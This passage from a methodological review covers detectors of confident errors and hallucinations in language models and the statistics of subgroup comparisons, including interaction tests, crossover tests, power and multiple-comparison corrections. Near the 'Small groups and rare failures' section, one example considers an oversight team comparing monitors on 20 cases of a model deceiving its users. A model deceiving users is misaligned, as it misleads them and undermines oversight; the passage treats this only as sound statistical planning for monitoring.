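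They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they took equal numbers of errors and correct answers and chose the cut-off that gave the fewest certain errors and uncertain correct answers combined. Between 9% and 43% of the errors counted as certain. These percentages cover only errors that models made despite knowing the answer, so they don't show how common confident mistakes are among all errors. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, February 2025), used the same measures with two kinds of added text and found 10% to 40%.

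Any imperfect measure of certainty leaves some errors on the wrong side of the cut-off, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether high-certainty errors were just noise by comparing the ones that different added texts produced. For Mistral on one set of questions, with certainty measured by probability, the overlap averaged 41%, compared with 14% for randomly chosen errors. The same questions therefore tend to produce high-certainty errors whichever text is added. This would also happen if each question had a fairly stable level of certainty, so the overlap doesn't prove that high-certainty errors have a cause of their own.

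Methods that withhold uncertain answers caught many errors overall but far fewer high-certainty ones, which is expected because those errors were selected for their high certainty. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer, or were otherwise meant to improve its accuracy, did worst. Probes detected high-certainty errors nearly as well as other errors, and a probe trained with extra examples of high-certainty errors beat the other methods by 1% to 5%.

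Probes did better in *HACK* than in the study by Cheang and colleagues. One possible reason is that the model knew the right answer in every case *HACK* examined, so its activations may have reflected a conflict between that answer and the one it gave. With an associated error, the model may never have learned the right answer.

### Internal features of uncertainty and error

If uncertainty and error had the same internal source, a detector of one would also detect the other. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they share a source, using multiple-choice questions. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features, few of them active at once. It labeled the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest entropy as uncertain,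 and left out the rest.

They then looked for features that were more active on uncertain correct answers, or on confident wrong answers, than on confident correct ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features were more active only on the uncertain correct answers, which links them to uncertainty. Another 255 were more active only on the confident wrong answers, which links them to error, and 102 were more active on both.

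Turning off a single uncertainty feature could lower accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points, while turning off an error feature usually changed nothing. Turning off 55 of the mixed features raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy by 75%. The model became far more confident but still got 37% of the questions wrong, so an entropy-based detector would probably miss more of its mistakes.

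The error features were almost useless for predicting whether an answer was right. Just three mixed features reached an AUROC of 0.787, close to the 0.805 for the entropy of the model's output. But both figures cover all answers and may depend mostly on the uncertain ones.

The evidence for a separate group of error features is also fragile. When Patel and colleagues divided confident from uncertain answers at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error features stayed in that category, and most of the others were reclassified as mixed. They also didn't correct for testing thousands of features. Their results support a partial separation between uncertainty and error in two models of similar size.

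### When low entropy accompanies an invented answer

Error detectors usually treat high entropy in a model's word-by-word probabilities as a warning sign, but this can mislead them on some kinds of answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested four small models on 100 questions with known answers and 100 meant to provoke inventions. Entropy detected the inventions with a pooled AUROC of 0.757, but invented citations had lower entropy than real ones. A model can easily produce a plausible author and year, whereas a real reference requires specific details that the model may have only partly learned.

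Mason and Anand therefore looked up citations and used entropy for everything else. When they could check 30% of the answers, this raised final accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8%. The gain was small because few questions involved citations. When they could check only 10%, accuracy was 81.1%, slightly lower than the 81.7% from using entropy alone.

Detectors that use activations can also rank answers in the wrong order. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested measures based on the geometry of a model's activations and attention. Two of them reached AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96 on irrelevant answers but fell far below 0.5, the level of chance, on incoherent ones. A third measure detected the incoherent answers almost perfectly, so the best detector depends on the type of error.

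A detector may even get credit for finding something that isn't an error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that existing methods were best at detecting responses that the paper classes as "unknown" and does not count as hallucinations. In one setting, uncertainty-based methods missed half of the confabulations, which contain no wording that signals doubt. The paper recommends reporting "unknown" responses separately.

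### Scores inflated by the benchmark

The way researchers build a test set can also make a detector look better than it is. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 detection methods on six widely used test sets. In four of these, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a false one, so differences in wording could reveal which was false. On HaluEval, one of the four, a baseline that only compared the wording of the false answer with that of the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98.

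That baseline doesn't prove that the other detectors relied on wording. More direct evidence comes from a probe that scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Some of this drop may have occurred because the errors were harder to detect, since a model is more likely to be confident in its own mistakes than in falsehoods written by another system.

Probes still did well on HaluBench, a set of freely written answers, where the best probe scored about 0.91. The wording baseline scored 0.77, so part of that result may also come from the text. On RAGTruth, where models answered from supplied documents, most methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but one that measured how much activations varied across repeated answers scored 0.78.

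*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) still reports high scores on paired answers, with AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval's questions from a measure of attention in the first layer. Resampling methods did poorly in the same study, and Aiersilan attributes this to the test format. Resampling shows what the model itself would say, so it reveals little about an answer that someone else wrote.

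A detector may also learn the habits of the people who labelled the answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used training and test answers labelled under the same rules, and acknowledges that its test scores can't show whether the detector is picking up support in the source text or agreement with those rules.

One remedy is to measure how much activations add to information that is easier to obtain. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the question, the answer, its probabilities and repeated samples into one baseline. Adding activations raised AUROC by about 0.039 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. When the models had to recall the codes of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques, the gain was only about 0.004, although activations alone detected errors better on this task than on the multiple-choice questions. An answer counted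 as wrong if it contained a code that didn't exist, and for Qwen the codes alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement.

### Using scores for each type of error

Nobody can classify a new answer as an "associated error" or an "unassociated error" without first knowing that it is wrong. So even if a detector has an AUROC of 0.60 on one type and 0.90 on the other, a developer can't set a separate threshold for each type in use. On this view, the pooled AUROC is the relevant figure because it measures the detector on the mix of errors it will encounter.

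Developers use test scores to decide how far to rely on a detector. A pooled AUROC of 0.85 may mean that the detector is fairly good at finding every kind of error, or that it detects guesses about obscure people but misses many mistakes about famous ones. Developers need different safeguards in each case. In the second, for example, they could check answers about famous people against an outside source. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two types of error separately.

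Developers can group answers in some related ways before anyone knows whether the answers are right. They can measure the model's confidence in an answer, ask the question again to see whether the answer changes, or check whether it contains a citation. Even the attention test works on any answer, since it only measures how much the output depends on the name.

Such a group contains both correct and wrong answers, so its AUROC differs from the AUROC for one type of error. In the semantic entropy example, self-consistent errors had an AUROC of 0.40 against all correct answers but 0.50 against only the consistent correct answers. The second figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust a consistent answer.

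The error rate within the group matters too. Suppose half of the correct answers about popular people depend on the name strongly enough to pass the attention test. Of every 100 answers, 26 would be correct and pass, and the 14 associated errors would also pass, by definition. Someone who trusted all 40 passing answers would be wrong 35% of the time.

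## How to test whether two groups really differ

Most of the reversals described so far involve comparing a figure for one group of inputs with a figure for another. Chance error affects both figures, so they almost never match exactly, even if the methods perform equally well in both groups. An interaction test compares the observed difference between groups with the difference that chance alone would usually produce.

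### Comparing two leads

Suppose method A leads method B by 0.06 on confident inputs and by 0.02 on uncertain ones. The standard errors, which measure how far chance typically moves each estimate, are 0.02 and 0.03. The first lead is three standard errors above zero (p = 0.003), and the second is less than one (p = 0.50). Because each p-value compares one lead with zero and neither tests whether the two leads differ, these results don't show that A is better only on confident inputs.

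Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, give the formula for comparing two independent estimates, E1 and E2:

z = (E1 − E2) / √(SE1² + SE2²)

Here the difference is 0.04 and its standard error is √(0.02² + 0.03²), or 0.036, so z is 1.11 and p is about 0.27. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.11, so A's lead could be much larger on confident inputs, equal in both groups, or slightly larger on uncertain inputs.

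Altman and Bland give an example from trials of hormone replacement therapy. In trials where the women were under 60 on average, the treatment reduced the risk of fractures by 33% (p = 0.03). In trials of older women, it reduced the risk by 12% (p = 0.22). The interaction test, which uses the logarithms of the risk ratios, gives p = 0.2, so these results are not good evidence that only younger women benefit, even though only the younger group's p-value is below 0.05.

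*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes the same mistake in an influential experiment on the hormone oxytocin. Oxytocin had a significant effect on how much money people handed over in a game of trust (one-tailed p = 0.04) but not in a game of pure risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin acts specifically on trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

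Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap cannot replace the test. For example, leads of 0.06 and 0, each with a standard error of 0.02, differ significantly (p = 0.03) even though their intervals, about 0.02 to 0.10 and −0.04 to 0.04, overlap.

When one gap is significant and another is not, the two gaps may or may not differ from each other. Florez-Zela compared two collections of driving video at matched starting scores and found a significant gap in deletion AUC for starting scores of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8, but not for 0.8 to 1.0. Applying the formula to his published intervals suggests that the gap at 0.8 to 1.0 is smaller than the gap at 0.6 to 0.8 (p about 0.01, before any correction for the number of comparisons). It is not clearly smaller than the gap at 0.2 to 0.4 (p about 0.15).

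The formula works only for independent estimates. It doesn't work for comparing D-RISE with EigenCAM in Florez-Zela's results, because the results for both methods come from the same detections. It also doesn't work for comparing one confidence group with the pooled result, which includes that group.

### The test as a regression

A regression can perform the same test. Let m be 1 for method A and 0 for method B, and let u be 1 for an uncertain input and 0 for a confident one. Then

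score = b0 + b1 × m + b2 × u + b3 × (m × u)

The coefficient b1 is A's lead on confident inputs, and b2 is the change in B's score from confident to uncertain inputs. The product term, m × u, is 1 only for method A on uncertain inputs, so its coefficient, b3, is the change in A's lead from confident to uncertain inputs. In the example, b1 is 0.06 and b3 is −0.04. If both methods instead scored 0.2 lower on uncertain inputs, b2 would be −0.2 and b3 would be zero, because A's lead would not change.

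When both methods have scored every input, it is simpler to subtract B's score from A's on each input and use the result as the outcome:

lead = b1 + b3 × u

Fingerhut, Uranues and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials*, tested a product term in a trial of a patch meant to prevent leaks after pancreatic surgery. When surgeons closed the pancreas by hand, 10.0% of patients with the patch had a leak, compared with 26.2% of those without it (p = 0.014). When they stapled it, the rate was 21.1% either way (p = 0.855). Despite that contrast, the interaction's p-value was 0.034, above the 0.025 threshold the researchers had set to allow for two comparisons. Applying Altman and Bland's formula to the published counts, in log-odds, gives a p-value of about 0.06.

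A regression can also use confidence itself instead of dividing inputs into groups. Hopewell and colleagues consider this the stronger approach for continuous variables such as age, because grouping discards information and the cut-off is often arbitrary. Suppose the fitted line is

lead = −0.03 + 0.10 × confidence

A then does worse than B below a confidence of 0.3 and better above it. If no input in the test set has a confidence below 0.4, the data contain no reversal, and the line predicts one only by extrapolation.

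A straight line can also miss a difference that rises and then falls. Researchers can fit a curve instead, but there are many ways to do it. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* cites a comparison of 21 methods for studying how a treatment's effect varies with a continuous characteristic. A simpler check is to divide the inputs into three or more confidence groups. According to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, a steady gradient across several groups is less likely to be chance than a difference between two, although each group is smaller and its estimate less precise. The result of any regression, straight or curved, applies only to the scale used for the scores, because an interaction in probability may disappear when the scores are converted to log-odds.

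### How much data an interaction needs

Detecting an interaction takes much more data than detecting an overall lead. Suppose a test set contains N inputs and A's lead varies from input to input with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the overall lead is σ/√N. If half the inputs are confident and half uncertain, each group has N/2 inputs, and the standard error of the lead in each group is σ/√(N/2). The standard error of the difference between the two leads is therefore

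√(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction, meaning the difference between the two groups' leads, is twice that of the overall lead. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, detecting an interaction as large as the overall lead takes four times as much data as detecting the lead itself. An interaction half as large takes sixteen times as much. *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain* cites the fourfold rule for medical trials. Because that study was too small to meet it, the researchers focused on the estimated size of each interaction instead of its significance.

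Unequal groups require even more data. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) gives the variance of an interaction in a trial as 4σ²/(p(1−p)N), where p is the share of patients in one group. For paired scores, it is σ²/(p(1−p)N), so detecting a difference in lead between the groups takes 1/(p(1−p)) times as many inputs as detecting an overall lead of the same size. The table applies this to a case where σ is 0.4 and about 500 inputs give an 80% chance of detecting an overall lead of 0.05.

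| Share of uncertain inputs | Multiple of the data for the overall lead | Inputs needed to detect an interaction of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 5,600 |
| 1% | 101 | 50,500 |

With only the original 500 inputs, split evenly, the interaction test has about a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.05 and about an 11% chance of detecting one of 0.025. A non-significant result in a study this size is therefore weak evidence that the method performs equally well in both groups. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such results can give a false sense of consistency.

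Crossover interactions, where A leads in one group and trails in the other, are easier to detect because they are always large relative to the overall lead. With two equal groups, the overall lead is the average of the two group leads, and the interaction is the difference between them. If A leads by 0.10 in one group and trails by 0.04 in the other, the overall lead is 0.03 and the interaction is 0.14. In a crossover, the interaction is always more than twice the overall lead, which makes up for its standard error being twice as large. A test set large enough to detect the overall lead is therefore usually large enough to detect that the group leads differ, although showing that A really trails in one group is harder.

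### Evidence for a reversal

Suppose A leads by 0.06 on confident inputs, with a standard error of 0.02, and trails by 0.02 on uncertain ones, with a standard error of 0.03. The difference between these leads is 0.08 and z is 2.22, so there is reasonable evidence that the leads differ (p = 0.03). But A's deficit on uncertain inputs is less than one standard error. A may be slightly ahead on those inputs too, in which case there would be no reason to switch to B for them.

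The usual test for a crossover interaction is Gail and Simon's (1985). Its null hypothesis is that A never leads in one group while trailing in another. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) gives the version for two groups. If the estimated leads have opposite signs, the researcher takes the one that is fewer standard errors from zero and finds its one-sided p-value. In the example, this is the deficit of 0.02 on uncertain inputs, which is 0.67 standard errors from zero, so p is 0.25. The result is significant at the 5% level only if both leads are at least 1.64 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions. If the deficit stayed at 0.02, reaching that threshold would take about six times as many uncertain inputs.

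The threshold is 1.64 instead of the usual 1.96 because false alarms are most likely when A has a large real lead in one group and none in the other. A false alarm then requires the second estimate to fall at least 1.64 standard errors below zero, which happens 5% of the time. If A has no real lead in either group, both estimates have to be that far from zero in opposite directions, which happens only 0.5% of the time.

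The test is therefore very conservative when both leads are small, and it will miss most small reversals. In *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024) construct an alternative without this weakness but advise against it because it can indicate a reversal when both estimates are almost zero.

Three drug trials show how much the results of the two tests can differ. Schandelmaier, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) describe the two cancer trials in *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, and *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes the stroke trial. The effects are hazard ratios for the cancer drugs and odds ratios for the stroke drug, clomethiazole. A ratio below 1 favours the drug. The Gail-Simon values and the interaction value for clomethiazole come from applying the tests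 to the published intervals.

| Drug | Effect in first group | Effect in second group | Interaction p | Gail-Simon p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panitumumab, colorectal cancer | 0.78 (0.62 to 0.99) | 1.25 (1.02 to 1.55) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Afatinib, lung cancer | 0.59 (0.45 to 0.77) | 1.25 (0.92 to 1.71) | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Clomethiazole, stroke | 0.62 (0.43 to 0.88) | 1.15 (0.85 to 1.54) | 0.009 | 0.18 |

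Afatinib has the strongest evidence of an interaction, but only panitumumab has significant evidence of helping one group and harming the other. Most of the interaction for afatinib comes from its large benefit in the first group.

Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, discuss a trial of cooling patients during surgery for a burst blood vessel in the brain. Among men, 69% of the cooled patients recovered well, compared with 57% of those not cooled. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The interaction between cooling and sex was significant (p = 0.03), but the Gail-Simon test gave a p-value above 0.2.

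Bayman and colleagues also estimated the probability of a reversal directly. They started from a probability of 0.16, and the data raised it to 0.64. But the probability that cooling helped one sex and harmed the other by a medically important amount (about 10 percentage points, by their definition) was practically zero. Evaluations of explanations can also set a minimum size for a reversal. With enough inputs, even a change from a lead of 0.001 to a deficit of 0.001 becomes statistically significant, but it is too small to justify using a different method for each group.

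With more than two groups, the threshold rises because chance has more opportunities to reverse one of them. Gail and Simon's own example, which *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reanalyses, compared two drug combinations in 1,260 breast cancer patients, divided into four groups by age and hormone receptor level. One combination did better in one group, and the other did better in the remaining three. *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, by Held, provides a short program for any number of groups, with sample data that match this trial. The reversed group's effect was 2.07 standard errors from zero, and the strongest effect in the opposite direction was 2.76. If those had been the only two groups, p would have been 0.02, but with all four it is 0.088. A single reversed group out of four has to be about 2.33 standard errors from zero to be significant.

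The Gail-Simon test also works for verdict flips if the researcher first subtracts the pass mark from each group's score. In the earlier example, a detector with a pass mark of 0.80 had an AUROC of 0.88 on uncertain answers and 0.71 on confident ones. If each score has a standard error of 0.03, the first is 2.7 standard errors above the mark and the second is 3.0 below it, which is strong evidence that the detector passes in one group and fails in the other. Scores of 0.81 and 0.79 would each be only a third of a standard error from the mark, so the evidence for either verdict would be weak.

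### Claims that a method works in only one group

Researchers often want to say that a method has an advantage in one group and none in the other. Hudson and Shojaie argue that no useful test can establish this, because no amount of data can rule out a tiny advantage in the second group. A significant advantage in one group and a non-significant advantage in the other doesn't establish it either, since the second advantage may be real but too small for the study to detect.

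They propose testing whether one effect is more than a chosen multiple of the other. In the first example, A's leads were 0.06 and 0.02. To test whether the first is more than double the second, we can subtract twice the second from the first, which gives 0.06 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.02, with a standard error of 0.063. With that much uncertainty, we can't conclude that the first true lead is more than double the second, even though the first estimate is triple the second.

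Assuming that there is no effect can also hide harm. Schandelmaier and colleagues point out that the reports of the panitumumab and afatinib trials described a "lack of response" and an "absence of effect" in the groups that did worse. In both trials, the estimates for these groups suggested that the drug might be shortening patients' lives.

### How often trials use the test

Medical guidelines have recommended interaction tests for years, but many trial reports leave them out. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those 35 used an interaction test. In a survey of 72 surgical trials, 27 reported 54 subgroup analyses between them, and 6% of those analyses used an interaction test.

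Reichmann and colleagues list four surveys of how often trials reported an interaction test. The shares were 13% in 1985, 43% in 1997, 6% in 2000 to 2003, and 27% in 2005 to 2006. The surveys covered different kinds of trial, so these figures don't show a trend. The second and third surveys are probably the two that Hopewell and colleagues cite. None of the four covers recent trials, so current practice may be better.

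When a report leaves out the test, readers can often do it themselves. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so an estimate and its interval for each group are enough to run both the interaction test and the Gail-Simon test. For ratios, readers have to take logarithms first. Schandelmaier and colleagues planned to calculate missing tests this way in a survey of 433 cancer trials. Readers can't do this for studies of explanation methods that publish only group averages.

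### Paired scores and repeated measurements

Both tests need a standard error for A's lead in each group. The best way to get one is to run both methods on every input and take the difference between their scores on each. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. On 400 inputs, treating the two sets as unrelated gives the lead a standard error of 0.018, while using the differences gives 0.0056. Without pairing the scores, the same precision would take ten times as many inputs per method.

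Correlations this high are plausible in removal tests because both methods start from the same f0. Pairing doesn't help when a researcher compares one method's scores on confident and uncertain inputs, because the two groups contain different inputs.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explained why paired comparisons are more powerful for language models, and Wang (2025) found that the gain can be severalfold.

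Treating repeated measurements of the same question as independent makes a study seem more precise than it is. Researchers may reword a question five times, sample ten answers to it, or plant several errors in one chain of thought, as Jia and Mu did. These measurements tend to agree with one another, so ten of them provide less information than ten separate questions. If each question has ten measurements with a correlation of 0.8, the correct standard error is about 2.9 times the one that assumes independence. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

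*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a difference between two groups reported as 3 standard errors from zero is really 1.2 to 1.8.

The paper solves this by resampling whole questions. To apply this to methods A and B, a researcher draws questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, keeping all the measurements for each question drawn. The researcher then recalculates A's lead in each confidence group and the difference between the leads, and repeats this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the recalculated differences is the standard error of the interaction. This works even if some versions of a question fall in the confident group and others in the uncertain one, which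 would make the two leads correlated and rule out Altman and Bland's formula.

Resampling is less reliable for testing a reversal directly. One shortcut is to declare a reversal if the two leads have the same sign in fewer than 5% of the resamples. Miller and colleagues proved that if the leads are correlated, this shortcut's false-positive rate can be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the leads are independent, the shortcut is valid but less powerful than the Gail-Simon test. A better method is to use the resamples only to estimate standard errors and then apply the 1.64 threshold, which remains valid unless the correlation between the two leads is below about −0.75.

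### Small groups and rare failures

The thresholds of 1.96 and 1.64 assume that the estimates follow a normal distribution and that their standard errors are accurate. Neither assumption is safe with only a few inputs. Reichmann and colleagues use the t-distribution, which sets a higher threshold for small samples. With five inputs in each group and a similar spread in both, the threshold for an interaction is 2.31 instead of 1.96. Bayman and colleagues cite a similar warning about the Gail-Simon thresholds and a concern that outliers can distort the test.

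A permutation test can also check for an interaction. The researcher shuffles the "confident" and "uncertain" labels among the questions thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. This test can mislead if the groups differ greatly both in size and in how much their leads vary.

To test for a reversal, the researcher can replace the normal test in each group with a one-sided sign test, which counts only how many inputs favour each method. If B beats A on all five uncertain inputs, the p-value in that group is 1/32, or 0.03. With four inputs it can't fall below 1/16, or 0.06, so the sign test can't show a reversal if either group has fewer than five inputs. It also tests which method wins more often, and that may not be the method with the higher average.

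AI researchers can often avoid small groups. A team testing an image classifier can usually find four times as many photographs, while a medical trial may be unable to recruit four times as many patients. The team can also choose how many photographs come from each group. Reichmann and colleagues call this quota sampling, and its main drawbacks in medicine are that researchers have to turn patients away and that the sample becomes less representative.

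Screening inputs by confidence takes little compute when measuring the model's confidence takes only one run per input. If 5% of inputs are uncertain, finding 500 of them takes about 10,000 runs, as many as D-RISE needed to explain a single detection with Florez-Zela's settings. Evaluators then need to reweight the pooled result to match the intended mix of inputs.

Quota sampling doesn't help when the small group consists of failures that are hard to find or confirm. Suppose an oversight team has 20 confirmed cases in which a model deceived its users and wants to know whether monitor A's lead over monitor B differs in those cases. If σ is 0.4, the standard error of the lead on the 20 cases is 0.09, and the standard error of the interaction can't be smaller than that, even with a million ordinary conversations for comparison. The team would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.17.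 Rewording the 20 cases or sampling more answers to them would reduce some of the noise in each measurement, but only new cases would show whether the result holds beyond those 20.

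## How many comparisons were made, and who chose the groups

*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) describes a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. After finding that aspirin reduced the odds of death from vascular causes over the next five weeks by 23%, the researchers divided the patients by astrological sign.

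| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Change in odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | +9% |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 | −28% |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 | −23% |

Aspirin appears slightly harmful to people born under Gemini or Libra. The researchers didn't believe this, and included the analysis to show how misleading subgroups can be. Yet an interaction test, using Altman and Bland's formula on the log-odds scale with the published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.003. That p-value is valid only if someone chose the two signs without looking at the deaths. Multiplying it by the 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve gives about 0.2, which is unremarkable. The Gail-Simon test for a real reversal of effect gives about 0.24 even without this correction.

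Some medical subgroups in the same trial were no more reliable. Aspirin seemed not to reduce deaths among patients with diabetes or a previous heart attack, and these differences were about as large as the astrological one. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group dismissed both findings. Among patients with a previous heart attack, for instance, aspirin cut further heart attacks from 66 in 1,483 to 38 in 1,454, so a complete lack of benefit was implausible. Grouping patients by diabetes is sensible, as is grouping inputs by confidence, but chance can still produce differences between the groups.

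*Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, by the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, describes a similar result from an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol. The only star sign with a significant benefit was Leo when researchers counted deaths on the first two days, but Scorpio when they counted deaths over the first week.

Subgroup findings can fail even when researchers planned the analysis. The American College of Cardiology's *Prospective Randomized Amlodipine Survival Evaluation-1* (2010) describes a trial of amlodipine for severe heart failure. The drug made no difference to patients whose heart failure came from blocked arteries, but it reduced the other patients' risk of death by 46% (p < 0.001). The researchers had specified this subgroup in advance and balanced the treatments within it. They then ran a second trial, PRAISE-2,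 on 1,654 patients of the type that had seemed to benefit. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013) reports 278 deaths with amlodipine and 262 with placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.09 (0.92 to 1.29). The two trials combined also showed no sign of a benefit.

### How quickly false positives accumulate

When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If 20 independent tests are run and none has a real effect to find, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

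Evaluations of explanations reach much larger numbers without trying. Four methods form six pairs. If researchers compare each pair on three metrics, in three confidence groups and on two models, they run

6 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 tests

If the methods were all equally good, about 5.4 of these 108 tests would be significant by chance. Testing whether each lead differs between groups adds another 108 tests, because the three groups can be paired in three ways.

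The 108 tests aren't independent. If two of the metrics are deletion AUC and average drop, A's lead over B on the same inputs is the same size on both, so the p-values are identical and only 72 of the tests are distinct. This overlap makes false positives occur together, though it doesn't change their expected number. A researcher who sees A beat B on both metrics may take the second result as confirmation, although it only repeats the first.

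Medical trials can involve even more comparisons. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2009) cites a review that found a heart trial with 23 subgroup variables and 17 outcomes. Testing every variable on every outcome would take 391 tests and, at the 5% significance level, yield about 20 false positives if no real differences existed.

### Three corrections applied to the same results

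Suppose researchers take eight classes of photograph and test in each whether A's lead over B differs between confident and uncertain inputs. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, with the limit that each correction sets.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
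| 0.019 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 0.022 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 0.034 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 0.210 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 0.480 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 0.740 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five results are significant. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for every test to 0.05 divided by the number of tests, so only the first result remains significant.

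Holm's method starts with the same limit but relaxes it after each success. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here the first two pass and the third fails. Holm's method always yields at least as many significant results as Bonferroni's and gives the same guarantee, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except simplicity.

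The Benjamini-Hochberg method starts from the largest p-value instead. Its limit for the k-th smallest p-value is 0.05 × k/8. It finds the largest p-value within its limit, here the fourth smallest, and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. This includes the third result, even though its p-value of 0.019 is just above its own limit of 0.01875.

Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of even one false positive in the whole set at 5% or less, however the tests are correlated. Benjamini-Hochberg instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accepted findings that are false. At a 5% limit, up to about two of 40 accepted findings would be false on average. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore suits a search for leads to follow up better than a paper that will rest on one finding. The proof that it keeps to this limit also requires tests that are independent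 or positively related in a certain way, and pairwise comparisons among several methods don't strictly satisfy that condition.

Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more inputs. With 108 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00046, so a result has to be 3.5 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given effect then takes about 2.4 times as many inputs, so the interaction of 0.05 that needed 2,000 inputs in the previous section would need about 4,800.

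### Shrinking the group estimates

Researchers can also adjust the estimates instead of the p-values. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group advised that when the evidence for real differences is weak, the best estimate for an outlying subgroup should give more weight to the overall result than to the subgroup's own data. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A simple version is

shrunk lead = w × group's lead + (1 − w) × overall lead, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

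Here SE is the standard error of the group's lead, and τ is the standard deviation of the true leads across groups. If the true leads hardly differ, τ is small and the overall result gets most of the weight.

Suppose A leads by 0.03 overall but trails by 0.05 in one group, with a standard error of 0.04, and τ is 0.02. Then w is 0.2 and the shrunk lead is 0.2 × (−0.05) + 0.8 × 0.03, or 0.014. This puts A ahead in that group, with about a 22% chance that it really trails there. If the group were much larger and its standard error were 0.01, w would be 0.8 and the shrunk lead would be −0.034, so A would still trail.

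The result depends heavily on τ, which is hard to estimate from only two or three confidence groups. The formula also assumes that the groups are interchangeable before we see the data. That assumption is right for star signs but doubtful for confidence, because several mechanisms in the earlier sections would make the most confident inputs differ in a predictable direction.

The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group also trusted the overall result because they thought that a treatment's effect might well vary in size between types of patient but would usually keep its direction, provided that doctors had already excluded patients with clear reasons not to take it. Nobody has established that this is true of explanation methods. A filler that works for one class of input but misleads the model on another could easily reverse a comparison.

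### Which tests belong together

Researchers disagree about which tests to count when correcting for multiple comparisons. They could count every test in a paper, or only those on one model or one metric. A workable rule is to treat tests as one family if any of them could have led to the same claim. If researchers would have announced "A beats B on some kinds of input" after a significant result in any of the 108 tests, all 108 belong to one family. If a developer has one model and has decided in advance to judge methods by one metric on uncertain inputs, only the six comparisons between methods count. Tests that other people ran on other models don't affect the developer's decision.

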